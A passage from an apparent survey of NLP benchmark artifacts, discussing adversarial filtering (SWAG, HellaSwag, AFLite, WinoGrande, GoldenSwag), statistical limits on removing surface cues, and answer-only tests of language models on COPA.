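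For each question, the language model generated 1,023 candidate endings, and the filter chose among them. In each round, Zellers and colleagues trained a classifier on a new random 80% of the questions. In the other 20%, they looked for wrong endings that the classifier could distinguish from the real one, and replaced two per question with candidates that were harder for it to distinguish. The classifier combined four simple models of style, which used features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and wrong endings that were too plausible.

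A word-counting program like the one that scored 67.0% on SNLI scored only 29.0% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. The best model scored 59.2%, and the majority answer of five people was right 88% of the time. But one model given only the endings reached about 43%, and Zellers and colleagues warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain", because their filter considered only style.

Within months, BERT scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how in *HellaSwag*. BERT scored 86.7% on complete questions and 74.8% on the endings alone. By the formula used earlier for COPA, adjusted for four options, the endings revealed the answer to about two thirds of the questions. With the context removed and the words of each ending shuffled, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly above the best earlier model's score on complete questions.

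HellaSwag then filtered the same kind of machine-written endings as SWAG's, using BERT-Large as the classifier. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, so a better filter alone would not have made SWAG hard for it. Filtering can only select from the existing candidates, and BERT could apparently recognise most of what the small language model wrote. When GPT, a stronger language model, wrote the candidates, the same procedure reduced BERT's accuracy to below 30%.

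### HellaSwag

HellaSwag used GPT to generate the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. For the WikiHow questions, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three, since a longer text gives a classifier more evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. Longer endings also seem to help people, so Zellers and colleagues compromised on two sentences.

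People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, and BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the best of any model tested. Zellers and colleagues concluded that BERT had mostly learned the peculiarities of SWAG and lacked robust commonsense reasoning. The best evidence that BERT had learned SWAG's peculiarities is that it scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG, although the two tasks are nearly the same.

The gap of 48 points between people and BERT is weaker evidence, because the procedure both lowered BERT's score and raised people's. The filter chose wrong endings that BERT tended to mistake for the right one. Crowd workers then replaced wrong endings that people found realistic, and Zellers and colleagues kept the questions on which workers were most likely to choose the intended answer. Before these checks, people scored only 60% on the caption questions, though they were still clearly ahead of BERT,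 which scored 25.5%.

### How AFLite works

WinoGrande has no machine-written answers. It follows the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose questions ask what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, so "it" refers to the trophy. In the twin question, "small" replaces "large", and "it" refers to the suitcase. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues explain in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) that the twins seemed to rule out answering from sentence structure alone. As with mirrored COPA questions, a rule that ignores the changed word scores exactly 50%.

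Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, paid crowd workers to write about 38,000 pairs of twins. Other workers checked them, and 53,000 questions passed. Sakaguchi and colleagues then applied an algorithm called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which deletes whole questions:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use this RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 or so into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. This step happens only once, which keeps the algorithm cheap.
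3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and picks option 1 or option 2 depending on the total.
4. Let the classifier answer every question that it did not train on.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 64 classifiers, each with its own random training set.
6. Give each question e a score:

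score(e) = (number of correct predictions for e) / (number of all predictions for e)

7. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer have a score of at least 0.75.
8. Go back to step 3 with the remaining questions. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 questions or when no more than 10,000 are left.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explain what the algorithm approximates. For a set of questions S, they define representation bias as the best accuracy that a family of classifiers can be expected to reach on questions held out from training. With training sets of a fixed size, this accuracy is just the average score:

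R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ score(e), summed over all questions e in S

AFLite deletes the questions with the highest scores, trains new classifiers and repeats. Finding the subset of a given size with the smallest R would be ideal, but it would require trying far too many subsets, because deleting a question changes what the classifiers learn and therefore every other score.

### A run with six questions

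As a toy example, suppose each embedding is a single number, +1 if the sentence's tone favours option 1 and −1 if it favours option 2. Each classifier trains on three questions and learns either to follow the tone or to go against it, whichever fits more of them. Each round deletes at most two questions, and the threshold is still 0.75. With so few questions, we can use every possible training set instead of a random selection.

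| Question | Embedding | Correct option | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1 | 10/10 | Already deleted |
| B | −1 | 2 | 10/10 | Already deleted |
| C | +1 | 1 | 10/10 | 1/1 |
| D | −1 | 2 | 10/10 | 1/1 |
| E | +1 | 1 | 10/10 | 1/1 |
| F | +1 | 2 | 0/10 | 0/1 |

In round 1 there are 20 possible training sets, and each question is left out of 10 of them. The tone points to the wrong answer only in F, so at least two of any three training questions support following the tone, and every classifier learns to do so. Questions A to E therefore get perfect scores, and F gets zero. The algorithm deletes two of the five questions tied for the highest score, say A and B.

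The four remaining questions give four possible training sets. Every classifier still learns to follow the tone, and this time the filter removes C and D. That leaves only E and F, which are too few for another round. They have the same embedding but different answers, so no classifier that uses this embedding can tell them apart. Following the tone gave the right answer to five of the six original questions, but it does so for only one of the two that remain.

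The algorithm removed the cue, but it did not take into account why a question was predictable. Questions A to D may have been perfectly good. E was kept only because of how the ties were broken, and F was never at risk of removal because its tone is misleading.

### WinoGrande's results

AFLite kept 12,282 questions. To check its effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each embedding to one number, its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. They then compared how this number was distributed in questions whose answer was option 1 (p) and in those whose answer was option 2 (q). Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

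D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

| Questions | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2.53 |
| After random deletion | 2.51 |
| After deletion based on word counts | 2.42 |
| After AFLite | 0.12 |

The comparison with word counts shows that the pattern was not mainly in individual words. But the fall to 0.12 confirms little more than that AFLite worked as designed, since the measure uses the same RoBERTa embeddings as the filter.

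A better test gives a model only the words around the pronoun. RoBERTa scored 50.0% and BERT scored 51.9%, so the test found almost no surface cues in those words. On complete questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for people.

RoBERTa reached 79.1% on the filtered test after training on nearly 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had filtered out as too predictable. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 questions that remained, it scored at chance. The smaller training set doesn't explain the drop, because training on 10,234 questions from the full set gave 74.7% on the same test.

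This follows partly from the method. AFLite deletes questions until classifiers trained on one part of the data can no longer predict the rest, so the remaining questions are predictably hard to learn from. But RoBERTa evidently learned something from the deleted questions that helped it on the filtered test. Either that test still has some of the same cues, or many of the deleted questions were useful examples of the task.

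An example of bias from Sakaguchi and colleagues makes the second explanation plausible. In a pair of twin sentences, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can solve both by matching a positive word with the thing the monkey loves. Sakaguchi and colleagues call this a dataset-specific bias, but a person would probably answer in much the same way, since it is common sense that animals play with what excites them.

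There is also good evidence that AFLite deletes real shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues planted an artificial cue in a simple dataset of points on a plane, and the algorithm removed most of the points that had it. They also trained RoBERTa on all 550,000 SNLI examples and, separately, on the 182,000 that AFLite had kept. They tested both versions on HANS, a set of examples designed to fool models that label sentences by their overlapping words. On its three kinds of misleading example, training on the filtered set raised accuracy from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on random subsets of the same size lowered accuracy on all three.

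### The 90.6% on COPA

One of the two RoBERTa scores on COPA in the first section's table comes from WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and then on COPA, and it scored 90.6%, compared with 86.4% when fine-tuned on COPA alone. They wrote that such results should be taken "with a grain of salt", because the scores might reflect biases in the older benchmarks rather than progress in common sense.

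The warning is reasonable, but another of their results limits how far it applies to COPA. RoBERTa scored 84.4% on COPA after training on WinoGrande and no COPA questions. It could not have learned the habits of COPA's writers from COPA's answers, so cues learned that way can't explain most of its score. It could still have relied on general word association, as the older PMI systems did.

### Twins that lost their partners

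AFLite scores each question separately, so it often deleted one twin and kept the other. About a third of the 12,282 remaining questions have no twin. This undoes part of the original design, because a rule that ignores the changed word always scores 50% on complete pairs but can score higher or lower on questions without a twin.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, found that only 568 of WinoGrande's 1,267 development questions still had their twin in the same set. A retrained RoBERTa scored 78.3% on all the development questions and 71.5% on those with twins, which implies a score of about 84% on those without. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the questions without twins are easier and may contain artifacts. They could also be easier for other reasons, but either way the overall score overstates how well RoBERTa handles the comparison that Winograd questions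 were designed around. RoBERTa solved both twins in only 58.5% of pairs, where random guessing would solve 25%.

Elazar and colleagues also looked for leftover cues by removing parts of the test sentences given to a RoBERTa model they had trained on WinoGrande. They deleted the two candidates, so the trophy sentence became roughly "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa then scored 53.1% on WinoGrande and 60.7% on the original Winograd questions. After filtering, the crowd workers' questions seem to have fewer such cues than the originals, which experts wrote by hand while trying to avoid them.

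### The 2025 audit of HellaSwag

HellaSwag stayed difficult for longer than SWAG. The 2019 HellaSwag paper estimated that, unless methods improved, reaching human accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics card. Methods did improve, and in 2025 Chizhov, Nee and colleagues measured 92% accuracy for Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Their paper, *What the HellaSwag?*, also argued that the benchmark does not measure common sense.

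They first had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which most people use for testing.

| Problem found by Claude | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical prompt | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Nonsensical wrong option(s) | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| More than one correct option | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Every option implausible | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
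| Labelled answer not the best | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

These rates come from one model's judgements. The 84.5% is less serious than it sounds, because wrong endings are meant to be implausible and are a fault only when they make no sense in any context. Chizhov and colleagues seem mistaken in blaming GPT for the ungrammatical captions, since GPT wrote only the wrong endings and the prompts came from an existing set of captions. Some of the grammatical errors may also be trivial, such as a sentence that starts with a lowercase letter. The 21.1% with more than one correct option is more serious, because a model can lose points there for a sensible answer.

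In the second part of the audit, an answer-only test, Chizhov and colleagues removed the question and compared each model's choices with those it made when the question was included. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same, and they concluded that the question "does not play a decisive role" in those cases.

Their own results for OLMo 2, another model with 32 billion parameters, show that that conclusion doesn't follow. In these results, the model's answer is the ending to which it assigns the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word).

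| OLMo 2 32B | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right with and without the question | 64% |
| Right only with the question | 23% |
| Right only without the question | 1% |
| Same wrong answer both times | 9% |
| Two different wrong answers | 2% |

OLMo gave the same answer with and without the context on about 74% of the questions, but it scored 87% with the context and 65% without it. With the context, it correctly answered about two thirds of the questions it had got wrong without it.

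An answer can stay the same because the model ignored the question, or because the question and the endings both pointed to the same option. Even if OLMo's successes with and without the question were statistically independent, it would be right both times on 0.87 × 0.65, or 57%, of the questions, which would account for most of the 74% agreement. To test whether a model uses the context, researchers would have to change the context so that a different ending became correct, as Srikanth and Rudinger did for inference.

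OLMo's 65% accuracy without the context is much stronger evidence against HellaSwag than the 68%. Guessing would give 25%, so by the earlier formula the endings alone are enough to answer about 53% of the questions. Contamination may account for some of this, although Chizhov and colleagues doubt it is the main cause, because models also repeated many of their wrong answers. BERT-Large had scored only 47.3% with the context and thousands of training examples. OLMo did better without the context, even though the wrong endings had been chosen because BERT could not tell them from the real ones.

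### GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues then deleted the flawed questions and released the remaining 1,525 as GoldenSwag. They removed questions with bad grammar in the prompt or any of the options, questions where Claude disagreed with the labelled answer or found another that was as good, and questions where the lengths of the options differed too much. Finally, they deleted questions that at least seven of their ten models could answer without the prompt. About 98% of the GoldenSwag questions came from WikiHow.

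On GoldenSwag, the larger models scored higher than on HellaSwag and the smaller ones scored lower. Without the question, the smaller models fell below chance, so the endings may still contain cues. If these models pick the most natural-sounding ending when they have no context, that ending is now correct less often than a random guess, and a program could beat chance by avoiding it.

The last step in building GoldenSwag is itself an adversarial filter, using ten models instead of BERT. Eight of the ten were small, and Chizhov and colleagues tested the same models on GoldenSwag, so the small models' lower scores may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The earlier steps could favour models whose judgements match Claude's, because they removed questions on which Claude's judgement differed from the answer key. GoldenSwag is probably a cleaner test than HellaSwag, but its scores don't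 show by how much.

### How filters leave cues and add new ones

Filtering against one model removes only the cues that this model can use. In the toy example, the classifiers could not distinguish E from F. A later model could separate them if its embedding had a second number that was +1 for E and −1 for F, whether that number reflected the meaning of the sentences or an accident of style.

Le Bras and colleagues tested this on SNLI by running AFLite with embeddings from three models of increasing strength. In each case, they trained RoBERTa on the filtered data and tested it on filtered questions.

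| Model used for filtering | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| ESIM, older than BERT | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa could still solve more questions when the filter was weaker. Zellers and colleagues found the same with HellaSwag's WikiHow questions, where BERT-Large scored 63% after filtering by the much smaller BERT-Base. Even after RoBERTa filtered SNLI, a RoBERTa model that did not see the premise scored 48.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. Statistical theory also gives reasons to doubt that any filter removes every cue.

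The last column shows that people's error rate nearly doubled after filtering, from 11.9% to 22.2%, which suggests that AFLite did more than remove surface cues. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may also delete questions that are genuinely easy. Ambiguous and mislabelled questions, which classifiers are less likely to predict correctly, then make up a larger share of what remains. Low scores on a heavily filtered set are also hard to compare. Phang and colleagues found that after filtering with the strongest networks, nearly all models scored between 35% and 45% on SNLI and MultiNLI, so a few more right or wrong answers could change a model's ranking.

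A filter can also add a cue by deleting too much. Suppose a cue points to the right answer in 60 questions and to the wrong one in 40. If the filter deletes 30 of the 60, the cue is right in 30 questions and wrong in 40, so a model that goes against it will score 57%. AFLite is partly protected against this because it trains new classifiers in every round, and they can learn the reversed cue. GoldenSwag's last step has no such protection because its ten models never trained on the remaining questions.

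SWAG and HellaSwag have another kind of cue, because their right endings come mostly from people and their wrong ones from a language model. Anything that distinguishes human from machine prose therefore helps identify the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues cited this risk as a reason for deleting questions instead of generating answers. Filtering can make the difference undetectable to the models available at the time, but the endings stay fixed while later models get better at detecting it.

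COPA is too small for AFLite, at least with WinoGrande's settings, which need 10,000 questions to train each classifier. Its closest equivalent is the Hard subset, which Kavumba and colleagues made in a single round of filtering with a RoBERTa model given only the answers. A single round is a weaker filter than repeated rounds. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 72.1% after one round and 62.6% after repeated rounds. An advantage over AFLite is that the answer-only model was not given the premise, so it could not remove a question just because the premise made the answer obvious.

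## Statistical limits on removing surface cues

AFLite stops when its own classifiers no longer find easy questions, so it can't show that a dataset has no cues left. Theoretical work since 2021 suggests that a large dataset will nearly always have some, and that removing all of them would also remove much of what a model needs to learn.

### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from a strict assumption. In a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the right answer. For a task with two labels, where x_i = 1 means that word i is present, this means:

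p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = ½, for every word i

Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Their example is judging whether a film review is favourable. The word "amazing" appears mostly in favourable reviews, but writers can also negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader looks at how it combines with the other words. They accept that a program for sorting real reviews should use "amazing", but argue that the program's success would then be poor evidence that it understands language.

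COPA meets the condition if every word found in only one of the two alternatives is in the correct one half the time, which is a productivity of 50%.

### How a biased author creates a cue

Gardner and colleagues model a biased author as someone who draws examples from an unbiased pool. If an example contains word i and has label 0, the author rejects it with probability r and draws again. They claim only that the results resemble what people write, not that people really write this way.

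Suppose the author draws 200 examples that contain the word, 100 with each label. The author keeps all 100 with label 1 and 100 · (1 − r) of those with label 0. The share of kept examples with label 1 is therefore:

p = 100 / (100 + 100 · (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is ½ when r = 0, ⅔ when r = ½, and 1 when the author rejects every such example. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples from the same author never brings the share back to ½. If the word occurs n times, the observed share varies around p with a variance of (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² · n), so a larger n only makes it settle closer to the biased value. (The paper prints the variance with an extra square.)

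Hiring more authors helps if their biases differ, because the biases partly cancel out, but it does not reduce a bias they share, such as one caused by instructions like SNLI's.

Replacing the workers with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain many of the same cues as the workers', in a stronger form.

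### The same bias in 500 and 50,000 questions

To find biased words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard significance test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ · (1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected without bias (½ for two labels), and n is the number of examples that contain the word.

Suppose COPA's developers had rejected one in ten (r = 0.1) of the questions in which a certain word was in the wrong alternative. The word's productivity would be 1/1.9, or 52.6%. Suppose also that the word appears in exactly one alternative in 20% of questions, about as often as "a" does in COPA.

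| | 500 questions | 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the word in one alternative | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected number with it in the correct one | 53 | 5,263 |
| Standard error of the share | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| z | 0.53 | 5.26 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.30 | 0.00000007 |

In 500 questions, this bias can't be distinguished from chance, since three in ten unbiased words would lean at least as far. In 50,000 questions, it would pass even the strict threshold that Gardner and colleagues used on SNLI, a z of about 5, which comes from dividing a 1% significance level by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary. COPA's word table, like the first column, is too small to reveal a bias like this or to rule it out.

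In Gardner and colleagues' model, a larger dataset gives more evidence of a bias but doesn't make the bias larger, so their statement that datasets deviate more and more from competency problems as they grow is a little misleading. A program that relied on this one word would gain half a percentage point in either dataset. But a network trained on 50,000 questions can estimate hundreds of such small imbalances fairly accurately and add them up, so weak biases may well do more harm in large datasets.

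The test flagged a very large number of words in SNLI, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to", "there" and "near". To see whether a model had learned these biases, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. The 50 words most strongly tied to each label raised its predicted probability by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 words least tied to it. In a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. The smaller dataset is a likely reason, though the two networks also differ. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single words are very unnatural input, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

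Researchers still use this test, but its results are easy to misread. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark on inferring what characters think and feel, compares four benchmarks by the share of words with a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. The shares range from 1.2% for ToMATO to 6.0%, and the paper concludes that ToMATO has the fewest word cues. But about 5% of common words would cross that threshold in a dataset with no bias, and very rare words can't cross it. A small dataset will also have a smaller share of words past the threshold than a large one with the same bias.

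### Edited copies

Gardner and colleagues also analyse datasets made by editing existing examples, as researchers did with COPA. Under strong independence assumptions, they prove that the edited examples are unbiased only if the originals were already unbiased, the edits change the label half the time, or the edits reverse the presence or absence of every word, which is impossible in practice.

Two existing sets of edits fit this result. In BoolQ, a yes/no reading task, edits changed the label about 43% of the time for the median word, and nearly all the word cues disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals.

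Balanced COPA works because Kavumba and colleagues kept the original questions alongside the mirrored ones, so the opposite biases cancel out. The rule of one half applies to edited examples on their own. By that rule, the mirrored questions alone would fail, because every mirrored premise reverses the answer.

### Balancing words, then pairs of words

A dataset can meet Gardner and colleagues' condition and still contain many shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this with four very short reviews. The last column, added here, shows what would be needed to balance pairs of words as well.

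| Review | Label | Label of the copy needed to balance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| very good | Positive | Negative |
| very bad | Negative | Positive |
| not good | Negative | Positive |
| not bad | Positive | Negative |

In the four original reviews, each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but each pair of words does. A model could get all four right by learning that "not" reverses the meaning or by memorising the four pairs, and nothing in the data favours learning the rule. The difference appears only on new sentences, where a model that has memorised "very good" as positive will get "not very good" wrong and can only guess at "good".

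Removing this shortcut too requires each pair of words to occur equally often with both labels. Because these reviews are only two words long, every review must be repeated with the opposite label. The text then gives no information about the label, so no model can score above 50% or learn from the data what "not" means.

Longer texts postpone the problem. A dataset can include "not very good" as a negative review alongside "very good" as a positive one. This moves the information from pairs of words to triples, which a model can then memorise. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all the information. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the shortcuts and leave enough information to learn from.

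Strong word pairs occur in real data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists the 15 word pairs most typical of contradictions in an inference dataset, and each appears with that label more than 85% of the time. However, negations are prominent among them, and a word like "nobody" is a strong cue by itself, so the list doesn't show how many pairs would still predict the label if single words were balanced.

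COPA partly avoids the dilemma because its questions separate the premise from the alternatives. Mirroring balances every combination of words within the alternatives at once, however long, but keeps the information that links the premise to an alternative. That information still mixes word association with causation. "Hole" and "patched" are associated words and also a real cause and effect, and counting words can't separate the two.

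### Whether every cue should go

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a perfectly balanced dataset would be desirable. Texts leave most things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, for example that people are happy to get a present. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model that has never learned them lacks common sense.

This argument applies with some force to COPA, which asks only for the more plausible alternative. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cause given its effect depends on two things:

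P(cause | effect) ∝ P(effect | cause) · P(cause)

The second factor is how common the cause is in general, which a model can estimate without the premise. Mirroring is designed to make this factor useless. An answer-only model that favours common events uses a legitimate part of causal judgement, but not the part that COPA was mainly meant to test.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and helps models generalise. Their other suggestions include adding more text with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn when a default assumption fails, and letting models abstain or ask for more information. They gave a RoBERTa model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model labelled it "positive" with 99.99% confidence.

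The third approach is to train on few examples or none, so that a model has little chance to learn a dataset's quirks. The COPA results for prompted RoBERTa support this. But Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that models can also pick up misleading correlations in pretraining, and using fewer examples doesn't remove those.

### Pizza, sushi and the meaning of words

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to the starting assumption that every correlation between a word and the answer is spurious. He imagines restaurant reviews with three parts: a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Half the reviews are positive. Three numbers describe how people write them:

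- α is how strongly reviewers favour pizza over sushi, with 0 for no preference.
- β₊ is the share of positive reviews that are direct ("was delicious") and don't use a negation ("wasn't disappointing").
- β₋ is the share of negative reviews that are direct ("was disappointing") and don't use a negation ("wasn't delicious").

From these, the chance that a review is positive, given one of its parts, is:

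P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2

P(positive | verb without negation) = β₊ / (β₊ + β₋)

P(positive | favourable adjective) = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

If 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones are direct, a review with a favourable adjective is positive 82% of the time. All three probabilities equal ½ only when α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = ½. Half of satisfied customers would then have to write that the food "wasn't disappointing". Real reviewers don't write like that, so it seems wrong to call the link between favourable adjectives and positive reviews a bias.

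Eisenstein distinguishes words by whether changing them changes the correct label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change whether a review is positive, so a correlation between "pizza" and praise is an accident of who wrote the reviews and could reverse in other data. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" does change the label, even in a perfectly balanced dataset where neither word predicts it. Identifying harmful cues therefore requires knowledge of the task, not just word counts. The cues most worth removing are those that predict the answer even though changing them would not change it. In COPA, "a" and "the" are mostly cues of this kind, while "hammer" in the toe question is not.

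This is a convincing objection to Gardner and colleagues' definition of a spurious correlation. It is a weaker objection to their advice on building tests, because a test designer may have good reason to use more negation than people normally do. More recent work tends to treat finding a correlation as only the first step. *UNMASK* (2026) counts any attribute that shifts the probability of a label as a data artifact, then tests separately which artifacts a trained model relies on.

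### When balancing works

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, based experiments on a similar distinction. They separate irrelevant features, such as the name of a film's director, from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as "not". A reader judging whether a review is positive can ignore the director's name but has to consider "not", even though that word alone doesn't determine the answer.

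They used one feature of each kind in MultiNLI: a pair of exclamation marks added to the hypothesis, and a large overlap between the words of the two sentences. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. With the exclamation marks, it did about equally well on both groups. With word overlap, it did much worse on the group it hadn't trained on. Balancing had removed the correlation between overlap and the label, but the two groups still required different knowledge.

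Joshi and colleagues also erased each feature from RoBERTa's internal representations. Accuracy fell only a little when they erased the exclamation marks, but a lot when they erased word overlap. This is consistent with the poor results of adversarial training on COPA, where the cue words probably also matter to the meaning.

Another approach is to compare data from several sources and keep only the features that relate to the answer in the same way in all of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the limits of this approach in a simplified mathematical model. If a misleading feature also relates to the answer in the same way in every source, even unlimited data may not expose it. When the sources differ, the number of examples needed in one version of the model is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much they differ. Sources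 that differ half as much require four times as many examples, so a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones.

Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data contain enough information to find the reliable feature, but no fast algorithm can find it. This second result depends on an unproved assumption about how hard a related search problem is, and the model is far simpler than language. The first result fits COPA quite well. The mirrored questions exposed cues that more of the original questions would not have, because the original questions all came from the same process and reflected the same writing habits.

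### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

If no procedure removes every cue, researchers might simply keep collecting questions that current models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They propose four criteria instead:

1. A high score should mean that a system is good at the task, so the test should cover the full range of relevant skills and have too few artifacts for a system to approach human scores without them.
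2. The answers should be reliably correct, with proper handling of questions on which people legitimately disagree.
3. The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
4. The test should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them.

COPA clearly does well only on the second. It fails the third badly now that models score near the top of the scale, because its test set has only 500 questions. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

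Their main objection to adversarial tests concerns the first criterion. Keeping only the questions a model fails removes those that test skills it has already mastered, even if the task requires those skills. It also rewards later models for being different from the filter model, whether or not they are better. Suppose a filter model fails 200 of 1,000 questions, and those 200 become the test. A later model that fails a different 200 would get every test question right, even though both models answer 800 of the original questions correctly.

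| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors on the 200 kept | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| Equally good, with unrelated errors | 200 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| Better, with only errors the filter model also made | 100 | 100 | 90% | 50% |

The best of the three models loses by 30 points to one that makes twice as many errors.

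*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) defends adversarial collection, though not in direct reply, as the two papers appeared in the same month. Dynabench is a website where people write examples to fool a current model, and other people check that the examples are fair. The paper gives most weight to worst-case performance because ordinary test sets had made models look far more capable than they were. On the platform's first four tasks, 33% to 44% of the examples were confirmed to have fooled the model.

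Kiela and colleagues concede several of the risks. They suggest using several different models at once so that a dataset doesn't depend too much on one of them. They would also score models on every earlier round and on ordinary test sets, so that old skills are still tested. They admit they can't account for models that don't exist yet, but expect a group of good current models to be a good enough approximation.

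These remedies are sensible, but accepting them means accepting much of Bowman and Dahl's case, since the adversarial questions then supplement an ordinary benchmark rather than replace it. Phang and colleagues think that filtering with several models might reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but would still favour questions on which annotators disagree.

Checking that people can still answer the questions is therefore important. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) scores benchmarks by how much harder they are for models than for people. It found that one benchmark, Bamboogle, contained questions that models answered better than people did.

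Adversarial data has better support as training material than as test material. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) studied collection over many rounds, and Phang and colleagues cite it as evidence that models trained on such data perform better. For testing, *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) proves in a formal model that repeated rounds have some benefit, but describes the benefit as "more subtle than hoped" and says it comes with a large increase in complexity.

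## Large language models that answer without seeing the question

Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on about 450 answers by COPA's writers, so it could learn the writers' habits. Large language models can take the same test without this training. The researcher writes the question as a text prompt, and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged. If the model beats chance when the prompt contains only the answer options, it can't have learned which words go with right answers from the dataset's labelled training examples. It must be using something from its general training, such as knowledge of which statements are true, a preference for common events, familiarity with exam questions, or a memory of the test itself.

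### GPT-3 on COPA's alternatives

There seems to be only one published test of this kind on COPA, and its models are now several generations old. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2 and GPT-3 in eight sizes. They gave each model only "because" or "so", followed by one of the alternatives, and took the more probable alternative as its answer. The table shows results for four of the sizes on the 500 development questions.

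| Parameters | Alternatives only | With premise | With premise, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 56.4% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| 1.6 billion | 56.0% | 69.0% | 71.6% |
| 13 billion | 56.6% | 79.2% | 84.2% |
| 175 billion | 56.0% | 85.2% | 89.2% |

A score of 56% is about 2.7 standard errors above chance, so the alternatives probably contain some cues that even a model not trained on COPA can use. By the formula used earlier, this score corresponds to about 12% of the questions, compared with 19% for the trained RoBERTa. As the models grew 1,400 times larger, the answer-only score stayed flat while the score with the premise rose by 24 points, so the improvement depended on the premise.

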